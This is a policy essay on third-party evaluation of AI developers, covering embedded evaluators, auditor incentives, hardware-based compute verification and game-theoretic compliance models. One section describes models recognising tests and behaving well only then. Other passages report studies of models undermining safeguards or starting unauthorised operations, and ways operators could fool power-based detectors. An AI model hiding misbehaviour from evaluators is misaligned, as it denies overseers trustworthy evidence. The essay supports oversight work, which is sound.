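On 18 September, Anthropic announced the consulting firm Accenture as its first partner. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced employee-like access for a team from METR, named SecureBio as another evaluator, and mentioned early discussions with several organisations, including Hugging Face.

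Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and a workspace. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that they can publish their conclusions without a veto from Anthropic. But Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can therefore limit how much of the evidence behind METR's conclusions the public sees.

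The first major result came on 5 November, when METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice its earlier rate, though figures nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

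Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic's reason was that the material could have helped other developers move faster. METR had the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that they are relying on METR's judgement, but they can't check it.

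The access exposed a difference between Anthropic's private and public risk reports. The public report, released in August, described the boost that AI gave Anthropic's research as large but short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate just below a factor of two and said the overall figure might plausibly have exceeded two. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Someone who read only the public report would have had no good way to reach that second conclusion.

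OpenAI has followed part of the way. Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations:

- **Apollo Research** will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine their own safeguards.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and expects to test its monitors as well.
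- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research organisation, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour.
- **Goodfire** will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

These evaluators are serious and their tasks are useful, but they do not have the access that Altman described. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program;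 researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that the company expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, and judges that it plausibly meets the White House Accord but not Altman's promise. That reading is fair, because companies pledged in the Accord to partner with external auditors or evaluators, which they can do without embedding them.

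Google and Meta have shown some willingness to share internal information. Earlier in 2026 they joined Anthropic and OpenAI in a METR pilot that assessed a single month. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* found that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations, but could not have made them hard to shut down. METR planned to repeat the exercise late in the year. Periodic assessments like this let outsiders compare several developers, but would not have placed any outsiders on site when an alarm was raised.

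### Who selects, who pays and who publishes

Some of the best evidence on auditor independence comes from factories. In Gujarat, a state in western India, certain polluting plants had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions for the state regulator. Each plant chose its own auditor and paid the fee. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try something else. Over two years they studied 473 plants, of which they assigned 233 at random to a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

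- Auditors went to plants at random, so a plant could not choose a lenient one.
- They received a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent engineers measured a random sample of the same emissions again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, such as dust and soot, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely plants differ), and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

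The trial shows that dishonest reporting under the old system was mostly a response to incentives, since auditors in the same business reported honestly once the incentives changed. That lesson should carry over to AI, where a developer can also drop an evaluator that displeases it, but the size of the effect may not. An engineer can re-measure emissions from the same chimney and compare the result with a legal limit, whereas two competent evaluators can disagree about whether a model is deceptive. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and a regulator that could close them, while frontier AI has a handful of developers, few qualified evaluators and no regulator with that power over every developer. Because the researchers introduced most of the changes together, the trial cannot show how well random assignment would work without the second measurements.

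Current arrangements in AI resemble the old Gujarat system in some respects, since developers choose their evaluators. OpenAI must also approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable because these people will see valuable secrets. But a standard should require the developer to give a third party its reasons for rejecting anyone. Otherwise, the developer could use a security check to exclude a critic.

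The evaluators' funding varies more. Anthropic pays Accenture, though *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so a harsh report could hurt both that business and its income from Anthropic. Transluce takes no fee for its pilot. METR is funded by donations and refuses money from AI companies and donations from frontier developers' staff, though it uses large amounts of free model access that the companies provide. Goodfire's position is the most delicate. According to a report in The Information cited by Mowshowitz, OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down.

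The other protections do little good unless evaluators can publish what they find. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain the limits of its work as essential. Transluce can also disclose which requests for access OpenAI refused, and its full report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so a finding about a prototype like the one behind the July attack would reach the board committee and nobody else outside the company.

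Formal rights do not remove all of the pressure on evaluators. After its spring pilot, METR reported that any company could have left without public notice before approving the use of its private information. METR also said that it challenged relatively few redactions and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not firmly defend and did not need for its main conclusions. It explained that its work depends on good relations with the companies.

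Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and too many social ties to developers' employees, some of whom work in the same research centre, and because Anthropic can revoke its access at will. An accountant with comparable ties would probably have to decline the job. METR later weakened part of this case by publishing, in November, a conclusion about the early warning threshold that cannot have been convenient for Anthropic. But that finding did not block a product or cost Anthropic a large contract. Nobody yet knows how a developer would treat an embedded evaluator whose report did, and a standard should not depend on the developer's willingness to tolerate such a report.

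A standards body could borrow much of the Gujarat design. It could keep a list of qualified auditors and assign them itself, at random when more than one has the right skills. Developers would pay into a common fund under a fixed formula, and a second team would repeat a random tenth of the tests. The developer could redact trade secrets, but the auditor would always publish its verdict, a description of what was missing and any refusal of access. Brundage and colleagues also propose disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Companies that spend billions on training can afford these measures, but finding enough qualified people would be harder.

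### Bank examiners

Amodei cites banking as a precedent for embedded evaluators. American regulators station examiners more or less permanently at the largest banks, where they attend meetings, read internal reports and question staff. The examiners work for a government agency with legal powers over the bank, so the bank cannot remove them after a bad report. METR has no comparable legal powers over Anthropic or protection from removal.

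Even examiners who work on site can overlook problems shown in the reports they receive. In 2012 a London trading unit of JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on complex bets about companies' credit (the "London Whale" affair). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the bank's main federal regulator, had about 65 examiners on site. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a US Senate subcommittee report, found that the bank had left important information about the unit out of its reports to the regulator. But other reports showed the unit breaching its risk limits, which it did more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012, and the examiners did not follow up in time.

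Working closely with a company can also make examiners deferential to it. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to review its supervision of banks. Beim's 2009 report found that examiners too often deferred to the bankers and sought consensus when they should have challenged them.

Evaluators at AI companies face the same problems with fewer people. METR's autumn assessment had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, at a company whose agents can produce far more text in a day than those staff could read in a year. Automatic alerts would help, provided evaluators receive them directly from the monitoring system. If a company employee chooses which alerts to pass on, evaluators will see only those the employee already considers serious. A standard should also require a written answer to each alert within a few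 days, and require that evaluators rotate before they and the company's staff begin to feel like colleagues.

### Independent verification organisations

The draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 provides for independent verification organisations. In general, such an organisation is a private body that a government licenses to check developers. The government sets the goals of the checks, and the organisation designs the detailed tests, which it can revise much faster than a legislature can amend a law.

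California's Senate Bill 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models. Developers could have used a certificate as a defence in some lawsuits over injury or property damage. This would have given them a reason to seek certification voluntarily, and verifiers could have won business by developing cheaper and more reliable tests.

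Verifiers may compete to be lenient. If a developer can choose its verifier, pay it and gain a legal benefit for passing, the scheme repeats the old Gujarat system with a larger reward for a false pass. Licensing verifiers helps only if the government checks their work and sometimes revokes a licence. The federal scheme should therefore assign verifiers or repeat a sample of their tests, and a certificate should not protect a developer that misled its verifier.

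### When models recognise tests

AI models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and some behave differently when they do. Apollo Research reports that its earlier work with OpenAI showed how models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. Good behaviour in a test therefore doesn't establish that a model is safe, since the model may be behaving well only because it has recognised the test.

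A test can become much less informative if models recognise it. Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 20% probability that a model would misbehave if given the opportunity. The test catches a badly behaved model nine times in ten, and a well-behaved model always passes. After a pass, the auditor's estimate falls to about 2%. Now suppose a badly behaved model recognises the test four times in five and then behaves perfectly. The test catches it only 18% of the time, and the auditor's estimate after a pass is still about 17%. The auditor and developer therefore learn very little from the pass, even though the developer followed the standard exactly and the auditor ran every test.

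More tests of the same kind will not help much if the model recognises that they are tests. Evaluators can make tests more like ordinary work, or look for signs of recognition in the model's written reasoning, though a model may not write down everything that influences it. They can also examine records of what models did during real work inside the company, which is one of the approaches Apollo is studying at OpenAI. An annual auditor could sample those records too, but an embedded evaluator can choose which tasks to examine while the work is under way, before the developer has decided which records to keep.

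## Checking claims about computing power and training

A developer can hide a model from its auditor by keeping it out of the test logs, but training the model still requires chips that draw electricity, exchange data and fill a building. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, in *Verification of Frontier AI*, calls computing power one of the most promising things to verify, partly because chips are physical and countable, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy.

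Hardware can help check four kinds of claim: how many chips a developer has, where they are, whether they are training a model or running a finished one for users, and how large a training run was. These checks help an auditor establish which models exist, and therefore which ones should have test results, but they don't show that a model is safe.

### The size of a training run

The basic calculation is a multiplication:

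> training compute = number of chips × useful operations per chip per second × seconds of training

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each delivering 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Together they deliver 4 × 10^19 a second, so a training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in the California and New York laws, takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. With 10,000 chips it would take about 290 days, and with 1,000 nearly eight years. A developer would therefore need a large number of chips or a long time to complete a run of this size in secret.

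Inspectors can count chips and days, but the chips' speed is harder to establish. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) puts the top speed of Nvidia's H100 chip at about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. The example assumes 40% of that, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. An inspector who knew only the number of chips and the dates could conclude that the run used at most 2.5 × 10^26 16-bit operations, and would need the developer's records to be more precise. Many chips perform operations on shorter numbers faster, so the standard should also specify how to count those operations. Otherwise, two developers could report different totals for identical runs.

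### Counting the chips

Shavit proposed a directory of who owns every AI chip. It would start at the factories, because in 2023 fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make such chips. According to the UN board, TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. Each chip has a serial number, which the directory would link to its first owner and then to each later buyer. Inspectors would ask to see randomly chosen chips. If a developer couldn't show them one, it would have to explain where the chip had gone.

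Cloud companies' billing records are a cheaper place to start because they already show what kind of chips a customer used, how many and for how long. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates these records as usable now. However, they omit chips that developers own, and a customer can split its work among several providers or rent in another country. A new directory of AI chips would also have gaps, because companies had sold hundreds of thousands of them before anyone proposed tracking them.

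### Checking a sample of servers

Inspectors do not have to open every server. If a share *q* of the servers run hidden work and inspectors check *n* of them at random, the probability of finding at least one is:

> 1 − (1 − q)^n

If 1% of declared servers run hidden work, checking 100 servers has a 63% chance of finding it, and checking 300 has a 95% chance. These probabilities barely change with fleet size, so 300 checks work about as well for 125,000 servers as for 12,500.

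But 1% of a fleet can't train much, and sampling works best against the largest secret runs. If the 100,000 chips sit in 12,500 servers of eight, the hidden share is 1,000 chips, which would need nearly eight years to reach 10^26 operations. To finish within a year, the developer would have to divert about 8,000 chips, or 8% of the fleet, and 36 random checks would then give a 95% chance of finding some of them.

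The calculation assumes that inspectors choose the servers themselves, that the developer cannot move the work before they arrive, and that they always recognise hidden work when they see it. If they recognised it only half the time, the chance of 300 checks finding the hidden 1% would fall from 95% to 78%.

If a developer leaves a data centre out of its inventory, no number of checks at the declared sites will find it. Inspectors would need other evidence, such as chip sales, electricity use, infrared images of waste heat or a report from an employee.

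### Telling training from serving

When thousands of chips train a model together, they calculate, exchange results, and calculate again, repeating this cycle about once a second. Their power use rises and falls with each cycle. Serving a model to users produces a less regular pattern because requests arrive and finish at different times.

A meter outside the building might detect that rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a data centre and found that such a meter, taking only two readings a second, could detect at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms 1% of the time. They also tried eight disguises. The best one, which varied the work in each step by an extreme amount, hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of observation still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small-scale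 training experiments, this disguise also required roughly two to three and a half times as much compute to reach the same result.

These results are encouraging, but they come from simulated power data in which the training run used 90% of the computing load. A developer that diverted 8% of its chips to training while the rest served customers would produce a much fainter signal. Other work with a regular cycle can also trigger the alarm.

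Measurements on individual chips are more precise. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) used a probe on the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip to distinguish training, serving and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Software readings from the chip itself can be about as accurate, but they are less reliable when workloads are disguised. Kimpson and colleagues cite a study in which accuracy fell from 98% to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised workloads. An operator might also falsify readings from a chip it controls, whereas an inspector can own and seal an outside probe.

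Most of these detectors learn from examples of training, so they may miss training disguised in an unfamiliar way. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead recorded only the permitted work and flagged anything that looked different. On one H200, the method detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with serving, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

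The detector's weakness is its reference recording. Kimpson showed that an operator could defeat the detector by running a little training while the inspector recorded the "permitted" work. Adding 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm threshold completely hid one kind of training, and the detector gave no sign of a fault. Inspectors would therefore have to control what ran during the recording. Kimpson did not test an operator who adjusted a disguise in response to the detector.

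Power is a much poorer guide to how much computation took place. The energy needed for each operation depends on the voltage, the length of the numbers and other settings the operator controls. A developer could run its declared work unusually efficiently and use the energy it saved for hidden work. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured how much the energy per operation can vary on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, a power reading alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use shorter numbers, which the chip processes faster. This is a cautious upper bound, but a schedule designed to keep total energy unchanged could still hide at least 41%.

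Stricter conditions, including letting the verifier re-run the declared work at known settings, reduced the bound to 5.9%. In a fleet of 100,000 chips, that is still equivalent to 5,900 chips, not far below the 8,000 that could reach 10^26 operations in a year. A standard could reasonably use power meters to look for large undeclared training runs, but should not rely on them to measure a run's size.

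Network equipment provides separate evidence about how chips are being used, because training needs much faster connections between chips than serving a model to users does. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would sit on the cables entering and leaving a cluster of chips. It would store a fingerprint of all the traffic, which is a short code calculated from the data. Any change to the data would change the code. The developer could keep the traffic secret, but if an inspector later asked for part of it, only the original data would match the fingerprint. The researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

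### Signed logs and re-running parts of a training run

Meters can show that training took place, but a standard may also need to know what a developer trained and for how long. Shavit's 2023 scheme was an early attempt to find out without repeating the whole run:

1. At random moments, built-in software on each chip briefly pauses the work and stores a fingerprint of the model weights in the chip's memory. The timing has to be random, or the developer could swap in false weights just beforehand.
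2. The developer keeps a transcript of the run, containing its training data, settings and a series of saved copies of the model.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, check them for tampering and collect the fingerprints.
4. For each fingerprint, the developer has to supply a transcript that would produce the matching weights.
5. Inspectors pick a few short segments of the transcript, re-run the training from one saved copy to the next, and check that they get nearly the same result.

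Shavit also worked out how many chips inspectors would have to sample. The formula is a longer version of the one for servers:

> s = (Tm / T) × ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q), where q = (H / aTC) × (1 − e^(−f × Tm))

Here *s* is the number of chips to inspect in each period of *Tm* days, and *p* is the desired probability of catching the run. *H* is the threshold in operations, *a* the operations a chip performs in a day, *T* the length of the run in days and *C* the number of chips the developer owns. H / aTC is the share of chips the run must occupy. Each chip stores *f* fingerprints a day on average, and the last bracket is the probability that a chip stores at least one fingerprint during the period. The formula guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the threshold, because a fingerprint from before the threshold does not prove a violation.

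The scheme needs far fewer inspections when it targets larger training runs. Shavit assumed ten million chips, one fingerprint per chip every ten days and a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days. On those assumptions, finding runs the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would take about 2.4 million inspections a year, while finding runs of 1.27 × 10^26 operations would take about 6,000. Shavit estimated that an inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year.

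Forged transcripts are a harder problem. A developer might falsely claim that a fingerprint came from the random starting point of a new model, or present one long run as several short ones. Shavit suggested requiring developers to start every run from weights produced by a known random-number generator, and to file a fingerprint of their data and settings before training. Filing in advance doesn't work well for reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of its training data during the run. Shavit described the scheme as a set of open problems, and researchers had already found ways to fool the re-running method it drew on.

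Even an honest re-run may not match the original. Computers round numbers, so adding the same three numbers in a different order can give slightly different totals, as *DiFR* (2025) explains. Over a long run, these differences can add up to a noticeably different model. *Hawkeye* (2026) addresses the problem by reproducing the differences between chips. *DiFR* provides a way to check a served model's output despite rounding differences. Unless inspectors can reproduce a run exactly, they have to accept results that are close enough, which leaves some room for cheating.

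*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a working successor that records every update to a model in a signed log. Each record depends on the previous one, so altering one breaks the chain. The system also replays a random 1% of updates to check that they produce the recorded result. If a developer slips in 100 false updates, the system has a 63% chance of replaying at least one. In tests on models with between 100 million and 2 billion parameters (individual weights), it detected attempts to add, remove or replace meaningful amounts of training data with near certainty. With the system running, training the largest model took up to 19% longer and used up to 11% more memory.

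Liu and Sharma designed the system mainly to help researchers trust one another's results, and using it to police a frontier developer would be harder. The fast version assumes the developer cannot break into a scrambled program running on its own machines, but a company with excellent security engineers might be able to. The log also covers only the run the developer chose to record, so inspectors would still need the chip inventory to look for others.

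### Checking without seeing the secrets

Developers will not hand their weights and training data to a body that also deals with their rivals. Confidential computing is one solution. Some modern chips can run a program in an encrypted area and issue a signed statement of which software and model they loaded. An auditor and a developer could agree on a testing program, run it with the auditor's secret test and the developer's secret model, and both receive only the score.

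*AViD Workshop 2026*, FAR.AI's report on a May 2026 meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, describes current versions of the technology as typically unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights fill several terabytes of memory. These versions also offer little protection against a skilled attacker with physical access to the chip, and a developer always has that access in its own data centre. Both sides must also trust the chip's manufacturer.

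*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes adding a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together. The developer would give inspectors digital fingerprints of its work as it went along. Later it would bring the original data to the neutral site, where an agreed program would check the data against the fingerprints and report whether the work had followed the rules. The fingerprints could come from confidential computing or from devices on the network, so the scheme would not have to depend on chip manufacturers.

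A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a calculation was done correctly, without revealing anything about the data used. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes proofs that a particular model produced an answer, that each step of training used the promised data, and that a finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs an auditor chooses. In principle these proofs are ideal for rivals, but producing them is very slow. Liu and Sharma cite a system that needs just under a second to prove one update of a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to size, a model with a trillion parameters could need about a day per update, and a training run has many thousands of updates. Proofs about individual answers are improving faster, and FAR.AI reports that real-time proofs for frontier models are increasingly plausible in the coming years.

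### How ready the methods are

Ansari rated 20 hardware methods in April 2026. Several have since had further tests, all of them far smaller than a frontier training run.

| Method | Ansari's rating | Scale of tests or use |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' records | Usable now | Already in commercial use |
| Power monitoring | Usable now for rough detection; near-term for identifying AI work | Real measurements on single chips; whole data centres only in simulation |
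| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research and development | No working prototype |
| Cryptographic proof of training | Among the least mature | Liu and Sharma's related signed log: 2 billion parameters on two chips |

Experts disagree widely about how soon these claims could be verified. The UN board considers it possible, today or in the near future, to verify how much computing power a developer has, where it is and how it is divided between training and serving models. But the estimates it collected for developing hardware methods strong enough for rival governments to rely on ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that rules about data-centre computation were not yet verifiable, but would be after five years of serious effort. They thought devices outside the chip might take only months to build and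 install, whereas new features inside chips would take years to reach enough of the world's supply.

These judgements differ partly because they rest on different assumptions about the opponent. Harack and colleagues deliberately assumed difficult conditions, including secret military uses and training spread over many small data centres. A company that operates under one country's laws is easier to check, because a court can demand its records and its employees can report a hidden project.

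Some larger trials have begun. The engineering firm Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that combines network taps with *DiFR* on a rack of H200 chips. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* sets out an 18-month project on two servers with 16 H100 chips, inside a government-funded research institute that runs real work on them. Lucid will try to verify where the chips are, what they are doing and which model they have loaded. One target is to estimate computation from power use to within 10%. The institute's team will attack the system using a plan Lucid has not seen, and the results will become public even if they are bad.

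Lucid had published a design but no results by early December 2026. The arrangement is still a good model for the field, because a company that builds a verification system has an interest in an easy test. Lucid acknowledges that nobody has worked out how to scale up from two servers to 100,000 chips, and that it cannot verify anything about undeclared chips.

A baseline standard could start with checks that already work. Developers could give auditors a full list of chips with serial numbers and locations, allow random inspections, and let outsiders install sealed power meters. They could also file fingerprints of their training records during each run. This would take little effort and make the records harder to rewrite later, even if the tools to check them fully took several more years to develop.

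### What a compute count misses

Better algorithms weaken any fixed compute threshold. If training became ten times more efficient, a developer could use 10^25 operations to train a model that once took 10^26. The 1,000 hidden chips in the earlier example would then need about 290 days instead of nearly eight years. A standards body could lower its threshold, but it would then have to inspect many more chips to catch the smaller runs.

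A limit on single training runs also misses research divided into many small jobs. A cluster of 100,000 chips that could complete one run of 10^26 operations in 29 days could instead use that time to run 10,000 experiments of 10^22 operations each, all far below the threshold. The developer might learn from these experiments how to build a much better model. AI agents make this more likely, since they can design and run experiments faster than human staff. To cover such work, the standard would have to count all the compute a developer uses for research. Chip records could help establish the total, but nobody can tell from a power meter whether a model is answering customers or designing its successor, so somebody would have to inspect the jobs.

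Heavy computation after training is another gap. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10^26 training operations if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it can compute more at the time of use. Developers can also add capability by fine-tuning an existing model or connecting it to tools. Ansari found that the training thresholds in the EU's AI Act and in a US executive order, since revoked, impose no duties on computation at the time of use. Many tools for monitoring use are already sold, but Ansari rated none of them adequate against a government determined to evade them.

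Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from serving. The model spends much of the process attempting tasks, which closely resembles ordinary use, and the updates that follow may take a small part of the total time. A developer could generate the attempts in one data centre and update the model in another. A rule that restricted training but allowed unlimited serving would therefore need to cover these attempts explicitly.

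These methods also don't help much once a model exists. Shavit points out that anyone who obtains the weights can copy them undetectably and run the model on hardware that no inspector monitors. Keeping track of copies depends on the developer's internal security. The EU Code, for example, requires a register of devices that hold weights.

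## Working out whether developers will comply

A developer may shorten a safety test even if it expects auditors to find out. Its choice depends on what it gains by breaking the agreement, what it loses if rivals find out, and how much it cares about the future. In the prisoner's dilemma, two developers chose once and both hurried. Real developers face a similar choice with every new model, so each can decide how cautious to be based on what the others did last time. Economists call this a repeated game, and it can make complying the better choice even without a court to enforce the agreement.

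### The repeated game

Suppose several developers have signed a baseline standard. A round is the time it takes to build and release one model. In each round, a developer earns one of three amounts:

- *C* if every developer complies;
- *D* if it alone defects;
- *P* once the agreement has collapsed and everyone is racing.

The dilemma arises when *D* > *C* > *P*. A developer values a payoff in the next round at *d* times the same payoff now, so if *d* is 0.9, earning 10 next round is worth 9 now. The others have a chance *q* of catching a defection in the round when it happens, and if they catch one, they stop complying for good.

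A developer that always complies earns *C* now, *d* × *C* from the next round, *d*² × *C* from the one after, and so on, which adds up to C / (1 − d). A developer that defects once earns *D* now. After that, there is a probability *q* that the agreement has collapsed, and a probability 1 − *q* that nobody noticed and everything continues as before. Complying is at least as good as defecting if:

> C / (1 − d) ≥ D + d × [q × P / (1 − d) + (1 − q) × C / (1 − d)]

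Multiplying both sides by 1 − *d* and collecting terms gives a simpler condition:

> d × q × (C − P) ≥ (1 − d) × (D − C)

The left side reflects the future profit a defector risks, and the right side reflects its immediate gain. The same condition applies to a developer that plans to keep defecting until somebody notices.

If *C* = 10, *D* = 16 and *P* = 6, defecting gains a developer an extra 6 at once, and a collapse lowers its payoff by 4 in every later round. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody has measured them for AI developers. If detection is certain, *d* must be at least 0.6 for the developer to comply. If auditors catch only a quarter of defections, *d* must be at least 0.86. A developer with a *d* of 0.9 would comply even if the chance of detection were only 17%, so imperfect auditors can be good enough when developers are patient.

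### If the race might end

That result holds only if more rounds follow. A developer may believe that one of the next few models will settle the race for good, perhaps because AI will then improve itself too fast for anyone to catch up. If each round has a 20% chance of settling the race, the next round has only an 80% chance of mattering, so *d* falls from 0.9 to 0.72 and the chance of detection has to be at least 58%.

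If auditors can manage only 25%, the threat of collapse no longer deters defection and the developer must have something else to lose. Suppose a developer caught defecting pays a fine *F* in the next round, if the race is still open. The condition becomes:

> d × q × [(C − P) / (1 − d) + F] ≥ D − C

The fine has to be about 19, or nearly two rounds of a compliant developer's profit. Somebody would need the power to collect it.

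Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that defecting does not help a developer win. Suppose winning the race is worth 100 and defecting raises a developer's chance of winning in the current round by five percentage points. The immediate gain from defecting then rises from 6 to 11. Without a fine, the required chance of detection would be 107%, so even certain detection would not deter the developer.

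Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then working at OpenAI, observed in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that very rapid progress makes AI development more like a game played once, which weakens the incentive to cooperate. But they considered a definite finish line speculative and thought the race might instead be an endless contest to stay ahead. METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models at about twice the earlier rate makes rapid progress easier to believe in, but does not establish that the race has an end. Compliance depends on what developers believe about this, so an agreement could work well for years and then fail when its members become convinced that the decisive model is close, which is also when the public would most want it to hold.

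### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the extreme case of a single race with one winner. Each of *n* teams has a capability between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

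A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity". At an enmity of 0, a team does not mind who wins, and at 1 it considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

Each team has to decide how much safety to give up. The calculation is simplest when nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety *s* by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the cut also makes the AI more dangerous in the one case in *n* where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when:

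> s = µ / (e × n)

If this comes to more than 1, teams choose complete safety. The probability of disaster is 1 − *s*.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. A team that knows only its own capability, *x*, chooses a safety level of x / (en − e + 1), so weaker teams take bigger risks. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*. A close second therefore makes the leader careless. With *µ* set at 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

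| Teams | Enmity | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity and extra rivals both raise the risk here, but extra rivals can slightly reduce it when capability matters more and each team knows only its own capability. With *µ* at 4 and enmity at 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

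Teams are safest when they know nothing about capabilities, which complicates the design of checks. An auditor mainly reports on conduct, such as whether a monitor was running, but developers could also learn from published test scores and chip counts how close their rivals are. A standards body could limit this by publishing only whether each developer passed and giving the detailed scores to auditors alone, but outsiders could then no longer check the verdict themselves.

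More openness can also reduce risk in the model. With two teams and both enmity and *µ* at 0.5, the risk is 78% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if all capabilities are public. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

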